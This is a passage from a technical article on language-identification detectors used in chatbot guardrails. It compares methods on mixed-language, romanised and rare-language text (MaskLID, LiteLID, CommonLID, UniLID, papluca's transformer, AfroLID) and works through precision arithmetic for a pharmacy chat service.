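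The rule for choosing labels matters as much as the detector. With the 0.3 threshold, OpenLID got 1.9% of the mixed Basque–Spanish sentences right. DIVERS-Bench used the same collection but always took the top two labels, and OpenLID got 16% right. However, always taking two labels gives every single-language message a wrong label too. In a router, the wrong label causes an unnecessary run of a second classifier and perhaps a false alarm. A gate that rejects unlisted languages could block an English-speaking customer because the second label was Dutch.

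Even people don't always agree on which languages a sentence contains. Burchell and colleagues give the example of a Spanish sentence that ends in the English word "senior", which could be a switch to English or a borrowing. *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching* (2016) reports that annotators gave almost 7% of the distinct words in one collection more than one language label. In another collection, annotators disagreed about "leggings" in a German sentence. Some of the errors in these tests are therefore disputes about labels, which matter little to a guardrail if its classifier for the sentence's main language can handle the disputed word.

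### Smaller pieces

Earlier research mostly labelled each word separately. *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching* puts the accuracy of programs that do this in the mid-90% range, but researchers usually specified the two languages in advance. Molina, Rey-Villamizar and colleagues (2019), in *Overview for the Second Shared Task on Language Identification in Code-Switched Data*, describe a contest of this kind with nine teams and two language pairs. The teams found standard and dialectal Arabic harder to separate than Spanish and English, which are less alike.

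A guardrail open to the public can't rely on messages mixing a particular pair of languages, so each word has to be identified as a short string that could be in any language in the label set. At Lingua's 74% accuracy on single German words, a detector would label every word in a ten-word message correctly only 5% of the time, if errors were independent. In the pharmacy example, "tak" is also Danish for "thanks" and Polish for "yes".

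Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, found that GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 on whole sentences but 0.31 on single words. It labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian, which was also its first choice for "same" and "lady".

Splitting a message into sentences gives the detector more text to work with, and LLM Guard, a product covered later, can match languages sentence by sentence. This works when one sentence is in English and the next is in Spanish, but not for "Please tell me which branch is open kal subah tak", which switches language within a single sentence. In six collections for which Radoła and colleagues had word labels, sentences switched language two or three times on average, and the text in the less-used language averaged 11 to 24 characters.

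Splitting text by script is more reliable when the languages use different scripts. A program can separate Chinese characters from Latin letters and run the detector on each part. This could help a lot, since all five detectors found both languages in less than 1% of the Chinese–English sentences in DIVERS-Bench. Detectors built for text in one script may fail altogether on mixed-script sentences. Burchell and colleagues found that Franc often returned no label for them.

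### Masking the first language

MaskLID, the method that Kargaran and colleagues propose, uses an ordinary detector twice and requires no training. It works on any detector that can show how much each word contributes to each language's score. With their settings, the steps are:

1. Run the detector on the whole text and record the top language.
2. For each word, rank all the languages by score, and remove the word if the recorded language is among its top three.
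3. If more than 20 bytes of text remain, run the detector again on what is left and record the second language.

The top-three rule in step 2 removes words even if they fit a related language slightly better. For example, it removes an English word that scores highest for Dutch and second-highest for English, so that word can't cause a false detection of Dutch in the second round.

In the pharmacy message, the first round returns English and, if it works as intended, removes the seven English words. The remaining words have an average margin of −2, so a second round would return Hindi with a score of 0.88. But "kal subah tak" is only 13 bytes long, so MaskLID stops and returns English alone. Lowering the minimum length would allow the second round, but short fragments could then produce false labels. When Kargaran and colleagues tested the single word "status" from a Turkish sentence, OpenLID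 labelled it Norwegian and GlotLID labelled it Kinyarwanda.

With GlotLID, masking raised the number of Turkish–English sentences with both languages correct from 4 to 91 out of 333, and the number of Nepali–English ones from 0 to 22 out of 712. In the Turkish–English sentences, the English parts it missed averaged 18 bytes, while those it found averaged 42. Masking also reduced the number of English-only sentences with exactly the right label from 486 to 459 out of 508. Raising the minimum from 20 to 25 bytes increased this to 473, but reduced the Turkish–English number from 91 to 67.

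Radoła and colleagues made two changes to this method. They trained a new fastText detector, LiteLID, on single words as well as sentences, which raised the average probability of a word's correct language to 0.50. They also replaced the round-by-round removal with an optimiser that compares whole assignments of words to languages. For one or two languages, its main calculation is to maximise

$$\frac{S_1+\alpha S_2}{T}-PK$$

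where T is the number of words, S₁ is the total score of the words assigned to the main language, S₂ is the same for the second language and K is the number of languages used. The weight α, 0.75 in their balanced setting, makes the second language count for less, and P is a penalty for each language.

In the pharmacy example, suppose each word scores 2 for its own language and 0 for the other. Using English alone gives 14/10 − P, or 1.4 − P. Using both languages gives (14 + 0.75 × 6)/10 − 2P, or 1.85 − 2P. The optimiser therefore reports Hindi only if P is below 0.45. Raising P reduces the number of single-language messages wrongly labelled as mixed, but it also means more mixed messages are missed.

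Their test covers eight language pairs and ten single languages. The table gives the average percentage of texts for which each method returned exactly the right set of languages:

| Method | Mixed text | One language |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID, top label | 0 | 97 |
| GlotLID, top two labels | 20 | 0 |
| GlotLID, all labels above 0.1 | 6 | 95 |
| GlotLID with masking | 30 | 76 |
| LiteLID with masking | 39 | 94 |
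| LiteLID with optimiser, balanced | 54 | 88 |
| LiteLID with optimiser, tuned for mixed text | 67 | 4 |

The balanced optimiser does much better than returning one or two labels, but it still gets nearly half of the mixed sentences wrong. Results range from 81% for Turkish–German to 34% for Hindi–English. The mixed test sentences had at least 20 characters, not counting spaces, so the optimiser would probably do worse on shorter chat messages.

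A guardrail designer might still prefer the last setting because it found 82% of the languages present in mixed text, against 76% for the balanced setting. It returns two languages for almost every text, which would be a serious fault in a tool for collecting mixed sentences but might only waste some computing time in a router.

The balanced optimiser took roughly 10 to 20 times as long as MaskLID. It processed 80 sentences in about 25 seconds on a desktop computer, or 0.3 seconds each, which is slow for a detector but may be acceptable in a chat assistant.

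### Hindi in Latin letters

If the customer had written "kal subah tak" in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, a check of character codes would have shown that the message wasn't all English. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* that all 22 official languages of India have non-Latin official scripts, but people often write them informally in Latin letters. This practice, called romanisation, makes languages harder to identify even when a message contains only one.

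Hindi and Urdu show the loss most clearly. Their scripts, Devanagari and Perso-Arabic, share few characters, so a detector can tell the languages apart almost from a single letter. But the spoken languages are similar, and many of their words look the same in Latin letters. Spelling in Latin letters also isn't standardized. Benton and colleagues list "sampoorn", "samporan", "sampuran" and "sumpoorn" as spellings of one word meaning "complete", and people use all four in both languages. Varied spelling spreads the evidence for a language over many n-grams, some of which may not have appeared in the detector's training data.

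On a benchmark of Indian languages, the best earlier detectors were nearly 99% accurate on native scripts. On romanised text, a transformer detector was just over 80% accurate and fastText was 71.5% accurate. Those detectors were trained on text romanised by a program that always spelled a given word the same way. The best system was 96.0% accurate on test text romanised by the same program, but 80.4% accurate on text romanised by people.

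Benton and colleagues changed the training text instead of the detector. Their program finds the eight most likely spellings of each word and picks one at random, weighted by likelihood. A fastText model trained on this text reached an F1 of 85.4, compared with 74.7 for the earlier transformer. Adding romanised text from the web raised the F1 to 88.2. Such text is scarce, partly because people who assemble web collections discard pages with low detector scores. The collections then contain little romanised text, so detectors trained on them also give it low scores.

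Some detectors have no labels for romanised languages. OpenLID, for example, has none for Hindi or Nepali in Latin letters, so a guardrail that uses it will always mislabel such messages or leave them unlabelled. GlotLID has these labels, but in Kargaran and colleagues' test it gave exactly the right answer for only 68 of 197 romanised Nepali tweets.

When combined with masking, LiteLID got 99% of the single-language Hindi texts exactly right, compared with 37% for GlotLID. But Radoła and colleagues romanised many of those test sentences automatically and added automatically romanised Hindi to the training text. They acknowledge that regular spelling made the task easier. Given the gap between 96.0% and 80.4% in the earlier benchmark, LiteLID's accuracy on Hindi that people romanise themselves is probably well below 99%.

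## Uncommon languages: the CommonLID tests

Detectors fail on uncommon languages for three reasons. A detector may have no label for the language, which is why OpenLID can't identify Hindi in Latin letters. It may have a label but have been trained on very little text in the language, or on only one kind of text, such as Bible translations. And even if a detector has learned a language well, so few people may write in that language that most messages given its label are in other languages.

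### Languages missing from the label set

Francoprovençal is a Romance language spoken in parts of France, Switzerland and Italy, and OpenLID-v2 has no label for it. When Fedorova and colleagues ran this detector on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it labelled 31% of the Occitan samples Ligurian. They found that four of the seven translations filed under Occitan were actually in Francoprovençal, so the test set had mislabelled them too. OpenLID-v2 had given text in an unlisted language the label of a listed relative, which Kargaran, Imani and colleagues (2023), in *GlotLID*, call an "out-of-model cousin" error, a term from earlier research.

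They measured the effect of unlisted languages by scoring detectors twice on the Declaration. First, the test and the label sets contained only the languages that GlotLID shares with one rival. Then each detector used its full label set on all the translations, which cover several hundred languages. F1, out of 100, is an average over the shared languages in both cases:

| Detector | Shared languages | Only shared languages in test | All languages in test | All languages, threshold 0.5 |
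|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD3 | 100 | 92.2 | 54.4 | 57.6 |
| GlotLID | 100 | 95.2 | 86.8 | 90.3 |
| OpenLID | 159 | 88.1 | 64.5 | 71.8 |
| GlotLID | 159 | 92.6 | 84.8 | 84.7 |

CLD3 lost 38 points, while GlotLID, which already had 1,832 labels, lost eight. A threshold of 0.5 recovered only three of CLD3's points, and one of 0.7 recovered seven. This is consistent with the earlier softmax example, where the scores depended only on how much better one listed language fitted than the others.

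A threshold works better on text that resembles nothing on the list. GlotLID had no Cherokee text in the Cherokee syllabary in its training data, so it gave sentences in that script almost equal scores for several languages in other scripts, often with Mandarin first. Because the scores were spread so evenly, even the highest would fall below almost any threshold.

These results favour a long label set, but some labels in a long set are nearly useless. For 167 of its 1,832 languages, GlotLID had an F1 below 1 or a false positive rate (the share of texts in other languages that wrongly get the label) above 0.05%. Some of these languages had fewer than 40 training sentences. A longer set also splits the probability among more related languages, so the correct label can fall below the threshold.

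An operator can keep the long list and add up the scores of related languages afterwards, as with short strings. Kargaran and colleagues do this for languages with several listed varieties, such as Arabic. Suppose a message scores 0.40 for Spanish, 0.35 for Galician and 0.15 for Asturian. No single label reaches a threshold of 0.5, but together they score 0.90, which is enough to choose a safety classifier that works on all three languages.

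### Adding the missing label

OpenLID-v3 has labels for Francoprovençal and Latin-script Serbian, which its predecessor lacked. The usual tests hardly register the change. On professionally translated sentences, OpenLID-v3's F1 was 97.7 and OpenLID-v2's was 98.1, over the languages both support. Fedorova and colleagues therefore also tested related languages separately, including Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian on Twitter. Each of the roughly 123 test items combined many tweets by one user. Precision is the percentage of a detector's labels for a language that were correct, and recall is the percentage of that language's users it found:

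| Detector | Bosnian precision / recall | Croatian precision / recall | Latin-script Serbian precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLID-v2 | 17 / 90 | 85 / 50 | No label |
| OpenLID-v3 | 37 / 76 | 80 / 55 | 100 / 31 |
| GlotLID | 17 / 48 | 36 / 77 | 82 / 24 |

With the new label, OpenLID-v3 correctly identified 29 of the 94 Serbian users and gave the label to nobody else. It labelled fewer Serbian users "Bosnian", so precision for Bosnian more than doubled, although most users with that label still weren't Bosnian. The test had only 21 Bosnian and 22 Croatian users, so these percentages are rough. The results still show that having plenty of text doesn't guarantee a correct label when the languages are this similar.

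Fedorova and colleagues also examined errors on parliamentary speeches by hand. Serbian usually has "mleko" for milk where Bosnian and Croatian have "mlijeko", and a reader can often identify Serbian from this spelling pattern alone. The detectors often misidentified texts with this pattern when the texts also contained words that Bosnian shares with Serbian but not with Croatian. About a fifth of the errors were on speeches with no feature that separates the three languages, and even a native speaker might not have identified the language of those speeches.

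Fedorova and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained a second classifier for each group of related languages, to run after the main one, but found no significant improvement on the standard tests. They also tried accepting a label only when OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID both gave it. This rule produced the fewest false labels on the standard tests, but the two detectors did not give the same label for any of the Twitter users. In a test on regional languages of Italy, the rule removed 45% of the Venetian samples. A guardrail that used it would often have no label for speakers of these languages.

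### Web pages labelled by speakers

Detectors that cover more than a few hundred languages learn most of the uncommon ones from religious text, because little else is available. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built CommonLID to test detectors on ordinary web pages. They took the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and MADLAD-400, a collection of web text sorted by language.

More than 80 volunteers, mostly from the language-technology community, labelled the text. Each chose a language they knew, read documents that a detector had assigned to it, and highlighted the lines that were in that language. They could also label lines in other languages they recognised. Anyone who completed 100 documents could become a co-author of the paper. The test has 373,230 lines in 109 languages and varieties. Only about 13% of the lines had more than one annotator, and annotators disagreed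 on 3.2% of those, mostly about which kind of Arabic a line was in.

The table compares F1 on FLORES+, a collection of professional translations, with F1 on CommonLID. The first two columns of scores include only the languages each detector supports, while the last also includes unsupported languages, each scored as zero. FUN-LangID looks for common letter sequences in 1,634 languages.

| Detector | FLORES+, supported | CommonLID, supported | CommonLID, all |
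|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| lid218e | 92.2 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| CLD3 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 34.3 |
| Franc | 80.4 | 61.3 | 39.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86.2 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
| AfroLID | 67.9 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

Scores on supported languages were 5 to 28 points lower on CommonLID than on the translations. The gap only roughly measures how far the translations overstated accuracy, because the two tests cover different languages. Short text is probably not the main cause, since CommonLID's lines average about 215 characters. The kind of training text seems to matter more. CLD2, which dates from 2013, was trained on web pages and did best on the languages it supports, whereas the training collections for GlotLID and OpenLID mostly exclude web text. GlotLID scored 93.0 on Bible translations in 927 languages, but for most of the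 uncommon ones it had also been trained on the Bible. For many of these languages, no other test text exists.

Some of the drop comes from CommonLID itself. The average gives each language equal weight, so the single line of Polish counts as much as 43,189 lines of Uzbek. Some labels overlap, such as "Arabic" and "Standard Arabic", so a detector can lose points for choosing one when the line is marked as the other. One published example of a GlotLID mistake is a line marked as Uzbek that GlotLID labelled Uyghur. The line is about religious freedom for Uyghurs and appears to be in Uyghur, so GlotLID was probably right.

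However, existing detectors selected CommonLID's pages, so text that no detector recognises had little chance of getting in. Some volunteers could label very little because the detectors had found so few documents in their language. Accuracy on those languages is probably worse than the CommonLID results suggest.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also asked four of OpenAI's GPT models to identify the language of text sampled from all their test sets. The best, GPT-5, came close to GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages, scoring an F1 of 91.8 against GlotLID's 93.5. On African languages, it scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6. GlotLID was trained on Bible text, which helps it in this comparison, and newer models may do better than GPT-5.

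### Learning from a few paragraphs

If training text is scarce, a method that needs less of it should help. UniLID learns each language separately, so an operator can add one without retraining the others. Meister and colleagues tested it with small samples of Wikipedia paragraphs in 235 languages, and trained fastText on the same samples. The figures are percentages of test paragraphs with the right label:

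| Training paragraphs per language | UniLID | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.5 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 89.0 | 13.3 |
| 50 | 92.6 | 67.8 |
| 100 | 94.2 | 85.7 |
| 500 | 95.6 | 94.6 |

Every language in this test had equally little training text, but in practice uncommon languages have far less than others. Meister and colleagues also trained both methods on GlotLID's collection, which had grown to 1,940 labels and has very uneven amounts of text per language. On the 56 languages with fewer than 500 training samples, basic UniLID had an F1 of 59.6, compared with 75.0 for fastText.

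UniLID starts by giving every word piece the same probability in every language, and a small amount of training text changes this only slightly. A language with little training text therefore gets a vague profile that fits text in many languages moderately well, so UniLID wrongly assigns text in other languages to it. About a third of UniLID's false labels were for 1,084 languages that together made up only 3.8% of the test lines, and nearly all of these languages had limited training text. Script also contributes to the errors, because many of the smallest languages use non-Latin scripts, for which UniLID's vocabulary has few long word pieces.

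### One rare language in a million messages

Suppose the pharmacy chain receives a million messages, of which 100 are in Somali. Its detector recognises 95% of Somali messages and wrongly gives the Somali label to 0.1% of the others. It finds 95 of the 100 Somali messages, but it also labels about 1,000 other messages Somali. If r is the recall, f is the false positive rate and π is the share of messages in Somali, the precision is:

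$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}=\frac{95}{95+999.9}\approx 8.7\%$$

Fewer than one in eleven messages labeled Somali are in Somali. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9.1%. For half of the Somali labels to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 non-Somali messages.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is not unusually high, since it is GlotLID's average over 76 languages in the combined tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues. They also report a lower average of 0.006% over 1,351 languages. Each misidentified text adds a false positive to only one label, so the average falls as the number of labels grows, even if the detector is no more accurate. If a detector misidentifies 10% of texts in a test with equal amounts of each language, the average is about 0.13% with 76 labels and 0.007% with 1,351.

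False labels also tend to come from particular languages. Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, uses the same script as Tibetan. In a test by Kargaran and colleagues with equal numbers of sentences in each language, 91% of GlotLID's Dzongkha labels were correct. They then repeated the Tibetan sentences 100 times to imitate a collection with much more Tibetan. The 103 false Dzongkha labels became 10,300, and precision fell to 9% without any change to the detector. The same effect increases precision for common languages. In another test, repeating the Spanish sentences 100 times raised the precision of the Spanish label from 34% to 99%.

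Fedorova and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Isaac Caswell and others that found this problem on the web. The study's detector had a median F1 of 98% on test data, but when people checked the text it had collected for each language, the median precision was 5%.

Names and web clutter account for some of these errors. In CommonLID, GlotLID labelled an English list of football clubs as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and an English reference to boxing records as Scots. Meister and colleagues found that Banjar and Scots were also among four better-resourced labels that UniLID wrongly chose unusually often. Both detectors were trained on versions of the same collection, so its Banjar and Scots text may be part of the cause.

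Meister and colleagues reduced the problem with a "calibrated" version of UniLID. It limits the probability assigned to word pieces missing from a language's training text. It also rechecks a text when one of the suspect labels wins narrowly, and may replace that label with a well-resourced language from the top five. On the languages with fewer than 500 training samples, F1 rose from 59.6 to 78.1, slightly above fastText's score. When the test contained only text in those languages, F1 fell from 85.7 to 82.0, because the correction also removed some correct labels. In a guardrail, a similar correction would keep some English messages from going to the Somali classifier, but would send more Somali messages to the English one.

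For the pharmacy, a gate that blocks Somali would turn away about 1,000 customers who write in other languages, mostly English and Spanish. A router that uses only the Somali classifier would send their messages to the wrong check. Also running the English and Spanish classifiers on all 1,095 messages, only about 0.1% of traffic, would avoid most of this misrouting.

### Labels for noise and for other languages

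Later versions of GlotLID have labels for text that is in no language. According to Fedorova and colleagues, one group of these labels was trained on random characters in various scripts and the other on web debris. They combined the two groups into OpenLID-v3's "not a language" label. These labels differ from the "undetermined" result that Kargaran and colleagues use when no language reaches the threshold, because a detector learns a noise label from examples and scores it alongside the languages.

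Text in a real language can get these labels. When Fedorova and colleagues first tried the two groups as separate labels, some unlisted languages got one or the other, apparently at random. In the parliamentary speeches, long, colloquial sentences with little punctuation often got the "not a language" label. Many chat messages are written in a similar way. A guardrail that skips text labelled "not a language" would let such messages through unchecked when they are mislabelled.

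Fedorova and colleagues also considered a single label for all other languages. GlotLID's collection has about 1,900 languages that OpenLID lacks, but for about 1,500 of these it has only Bible text, which GlotLID's developers consider unreliable. A combined label would also be hard for fastText to learn, because fastText has one set of weights per label and languages such as Chechen, Romansh and Low German share few n-grams. Fedorova and colleagues recommend separate labels for the roughly 150 languages with enough text.

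### From web pages to chat messages

A detector that scores low on CommonLID will probably struggle with chat messages too, unless its errors come from menus, references and other clutter that customers don't type. The average CommonLID line is six times as long as the question about the pharmacy's opening hours, so it gives the detector more text to work from.

A high score on CommonLID is less informative. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues removed lines of fewer than ten characters and asked annotators to label mixed lines with the dominant language. The test therefore contains few of the short and mixed messages that caused trouble in the earlier tests. Its mix of languages also differs greatly from a pharmacy's, so its scores can't predict the precision of a rare label there.

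Operators can estimate the false positive rate for Somali on their service by running the detector on 100,000 messages known to be in English or Spanish and calculating the share it labels Somali. A Somali speaker can then estimate precision by reading a sample of all the service's messages that the detector labels Somali.

Recall is harder to measure. In the example, the five missed Somali messages are among 998,905 without the Somali label, so a random sample of those would need about 200,000 messages to include one on average. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues let detectors choose web pages because they had the same difficulty. A company can instead ask Somali speakers to write typical questions, or use messages from customers who chose Somali in a language menu. Both samples are independent of the detector being tested, though they don't fully represent the other customers. Even if the detector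 had perfect recall, the safety classifier would need a separate test in Somali.

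## Replacing a lightweight detector with a transformer

The pharmacy's detector mislabels single words, mixed messages and many messages in uncommon languages. A transformer detector is an obvious upgrade because it can use the rest of a sentence to interpret an ambiguous word. By contrast, fastText looks up the same vector for "tak" whether the message around it is Hindi, Danish or Polish. LLM Guard filters languages with a transformer detector, while NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails uses a lightweight one to choose the language of its refusals.

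### How a transformer labels a message

Many transformer detectors start from XLM-RoBERTa, a network that Facebook's researchers trained on web text in 100 languages. During that training, a program hid some of the words and the network learned to predict them from the rest. To make a language detector, a developer adds a new final layer and trains the network a little further on labelled text. The detector then processes a message in four steps:

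1. A tokenizer splits the message into subword tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 250,000. A common word is usually one token, while a rare or misspelled word becomes several.
2. The network looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token.
3. Twelve layers adjust each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens, through a calculation called attention.
4. The network takes one vector to represent the whole message, and the added layer converts it into a score for each language.

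Attention is the main difference from fastText. From each token's current vector, the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m}e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}},\qquad u_i=\sum_j w_{ij}v_j$$

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and u_i is the mixture that the network uses to update token i.

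The mixed message to the pharmacy ends with "open kal subah tak". If each word is one token and the exponents for "tak" are 0 with "open", 2 with "kal", 2 with "subah" and 1 with itself, the weights are 0.05, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.15. The other two Hindi words therefore contribute 80% of the mixture, and later layers work with a vector for "tak" that contains evidence of Hindi. Each layer makes 12 calculations like this in parallel, and training determines which tokens influence one another.

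The vector in step 4, called the "pooled" vector, usually belongs to a marker that the tokenizer puts at the start of every message. The marker has no meaning of its own, but attention adds information from all the tokens to its vector. The final layer turns this vector into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in fastText.

### Where context helps

Context could prevent mistakes like GlotLID labeling "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. A transformer can process "same" together with "how u doing" and give less weight to the Norwegian interpretation. It could also learn that a name like Jane is weak evidence of English when the words around it are Danish.

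A transformer can't use surrounding words to identify the language of a one-word message such as "farmacia". Context also doesn't help when the language is missing from the label set.

Mixed-language messages are less clear-cut. The pooled vector may well contain evidence of both English and Hindi, but softmax divides a fixed total probability among the languages, and training on single-language text teaches the network to give nearly all of it to one. A developer could replace softmax with a separate score for each language, as MultiLID does, or label each word in context by applying the final layer to every token instead of the pooled vector. Both changes work best with mixed-language training text, which is scarce.

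### The papluca detector

LLM Guard uses *xlm-roberta-base-language-detection*, a detector published by the Hugging Face user papluca. Its model page describes it as XLM-RoBERTa with a linear layer on the pooled output. It has labels for 20 languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese.

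The training text dates from a course event in November 2021. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Language Identification dataset*, it combines Amazon product reviews with two sentence collections used to test language understanding. Each language has 4,500 texts, of which 3,500 are for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. The card's example is a six-word French product review.

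The transformer was 99.6% accurate on the 10,000 test texts, making 40 mistakes. The page gives a baseline of 98.5%, or about 150 mistakes, for langid.py, which papluca restricted to the same 20 languages. The comparison favours the transformer, because its training and test texts came from the same three sources and langid.py wasn't trained on them.

Scores vary between languages more than the average indicates. Each detector missed 18 of the 500 Bulgarian texts, so some of those texts may be mislabelled or unusually hard. The transformer also labelled about 17 texts in other languages as Spanish, while langid.py made no such errors. These errors would cause a gate that admits Spanish to let through text in other languages.

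### A lightweight detector on the same texts

NVIDIA tested fast-langdetect, a package built around fastText's 176-language detector, on 40,500 texts from papluca's collection. NVIDIA's *Content Safety* page reports 99.71% accuracy. This is slightly higher than the transformer's 99.6%, but the two figures probably cover different languages.

The full collection has 90,000 texts, or 4,500 in each of 20 languages. NVIDIA doesn't list the languages in its test, but 40,500 is exactly nine times 4,500, and NeMo Guardrails has refusal messages in nine languages, all of which are in the collection. The test was therefore probably limited to Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. Averaging papluca's published results over those nine gives a fairer comparison:

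| Detector | Languages in the test | Languages it could return | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| papluca's transformer | 20 | 20 | 99.6% |
| langid.py | 20 | 20 | 98.5% |
| papluca's transformer | The nine | 20 | 99.8% |
| langid.py | The nine | 20 | 98.2% |
| fast-langdetect | Probably the nine | 176 | 99.7% |

The transformer made 11 mistakes on 4,500 texts, and fast-langdetect would make 13 at its error rate. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. fast-langdetect also had the harder task, with 176 possible labels and no training on these sources.

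The nine languages are easy to tell apart. Arabic, Hindi and Thai each use a script that none of the others use, and the four written in Latin letters don't include a pair as similar as Spanish and Portuguese. With results this close to 100%, no detector can show much of an advantage, so they don't show which one would do better on difficult messages.

NVIDIA's second test is closer to what a guardrail does, because it used 336,283 texts from a dataset for training safety classifiers. fast-langdetect was 99.35% accurate, which means it mislabeled about 2,200 texts. NVIDIA doesn't list the languages in this test either, and papluca's page has no result on this dataset.

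### Short messages

Ayoub El Qadi's *Language Detection: A Comparative Analysis of Modern Approaches* (2025), a post for the security company NeuralTrust, describes a test of papluca's detector on 510 short texts, such as "Hello world" and flight updates. The text gives the detector's accuracy as about 75%, compared with 94.7% for two lightweight pipelines, but the results table gives 94.7% for all three. The test languages also include Swedish, Romanian, Czech, Hungarian and Ukrainian, for which papluca's detector has no labels. Even if 75% is correct, the missing labels could explain much of the drop.

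Van der Goot's comparison is more reliable. He retrained five designs on the same data: TextCat, naive Bayes, fastText, an LSTM and Glot500, a relative of XLM-RoBERTa that covers about 500 languages. He capped the texts at 10, 100 or 1,000 characters. Glot500 did well in most settings but clearly broke down at 10 characters, or when it had only 10 training examples per language. In most settings, a limit of 100 characters worked as well as one of 1,000.

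This seems to conflict with the earlier keyboard research, in which an LSTM beat fastText on ten-character strings. That LSTM processed single characters and was trained specifically on strings of that length. Ten characters may give a transformer only two or three subword tokens to relate to one another.

A transformer can still help with slightly longer messages. The Hugging Face page for *lid-neural-25.1*, an XLM-RoBERTa detector for 25 languages, reports 98.2% accuracy on questions and search queries, compared with 97.3% for a fastText version. On these figures, the transformer makes a third fewer errors. The developer offers separate versions for short and long text, which suggests that training on the right length matters for both designs.

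### Unfamiliar kinds of text

Van der Goot also trained each design on encyclopedia, news and religious text together, then tested it on those sources and on two it had not trained on. The figures are percentages of correct labels:

| Design | Encyclopedia | News | Religious | Declaration of Human Rights | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCat | 90.0 | 89.7 | 90.9 | 79.1 | 76.7 |
| Naive Bayes | 95.5 | 95.1 | 96.2 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
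| fastText | 96.6 | 96.1 | 97.9 | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| LSTM | 93.3 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 78.5 | 53.7 |
| Glot500 | 97.8 | 96.7 | 98.9 | 86.3 | 69.9 |

The transformer led on every source except social media, where naive Bayes beat it by almost 16 points. Even TextCat beat the transformer there. Social media is the closest of the five sources to chat messages, so this column matters most to the pharmacy.

More varied training text made the transformer worse on social media. It scored 82.5% after training on religious text alone and 79.7% on encyclopedia text alone, but 69.9% after training on all three sources. Van der Goot treats this as an outlier and does not explain it. A large network can closely fit features of its training sources that have little to do with language, but the experiment doesn't show whether that happened here.

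Names remained difficult even with context. Van der Goot found that when a version of Glot500 covering 2,034 languages wrongly labeled text as English, the text was mainly short sentences, quotations and sentences with names. The detector also overused the label for Yakkha, a language of Nepal, because its Yakkha training data contained computer code.

Glot500 had an overall accuracy of 94.4% on the 2,034 languages, compared with 93.4% for fastText, so it made about 15% fewer errors. In another setting with 100 languages, Glot500 had about 89 times as many learned weights as fastText. Gaps in Glot500's vocabulary left two languages with more than 40% unknown tokens, but their results were not among the worst, apparently because their remaining tokens were distinctive.

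There is little evidence on how well transformer detectors handle mixed-language text. Ojo and colleagues tested no transformer detectors in DIVERS-Bench, and papluca's page reports no test on mixed sentences. El Qadi claims in a post that papluca's detector handles mixed text well but gives no supporting results.

### AfroLID and its successors

papluca's detector has no label for Somali. A transformer for African languages would be one way to add it. Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues (2022), in *AfroLID*, describe a detector for 517 African languages and varieties. It has the same general shape as XLM-RoBERTa, with about 200 million weights, but they trained it from scratch on up to 5,000 sentences per language.

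Splitting the text into subword pieces gave an F1 of 96.0 out of 100 on the test set, compared with 89.0 for whole words and 81.2 for single characters. Subword pieces can capture a common prefix or ending that a whole-word vocabulary would miss, and they give the network fewer units to combine than single characters do.

AfroLID scored 91.6 on the 88 languages it shares with the trigram detector Franc, which scored 74.8. It scored 95 on Somali, where CLD3 scored 92, but only 50 on Zulu, where CLD3 scored 89. AfroLID has more labels than CLD3 for close relatives of Zulu, and in about 70% of its errors on South African languages, it mistook one South African language for another.

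Adebara and colleagues then ran AfroLID on 6,940 tweets from Africa that Twitter's own detector had left as "undefined". AfroLID assigned them to 242 African languages. Native speakers checked three of the labels:

| Label | Tweets | Correct | Mixed with another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 333 | 105 | 18 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 28 | 2 | 1 |
| Yoruba | 16 | 7 | 2 |

Only 114 of the 377 labels, or 30%, were fully correct. These tweets were hard, since another detector had already failed on them. AfroLID also has no label for English or French, so any tweet in those languages had to get an African label. A guardrail could run AfroLID after a general detector, but shouldn't use it alone on traffic that is mostly English and Spanish.

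A successor covers 640 languages. Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2026), in *AfroScope*, retrained AfroLID and two other transformers on several collections, including the one behind GlotLID. This gives a rare comparison of a transformer and fastText on the same training text. The table shows F1 for one of the transformers, Serengeti, before and after they switched to their own broader collection:

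| Test | GlotLID (fastText) | Serengeti, GlotLID's text | Serengeti, AfroScope's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ translations | 95.3 | 95.8 | 95.0 |
| SmolSent translations | 80.2 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| CommonLID, African languages | 94.3 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Declaration of Human Rights | 74.0 | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| News | 90.9 | 84.0 | 87.7 |
| Stories | 77.0 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| AfroScope's own test | 71.9 | 69.2 | 95.8 |

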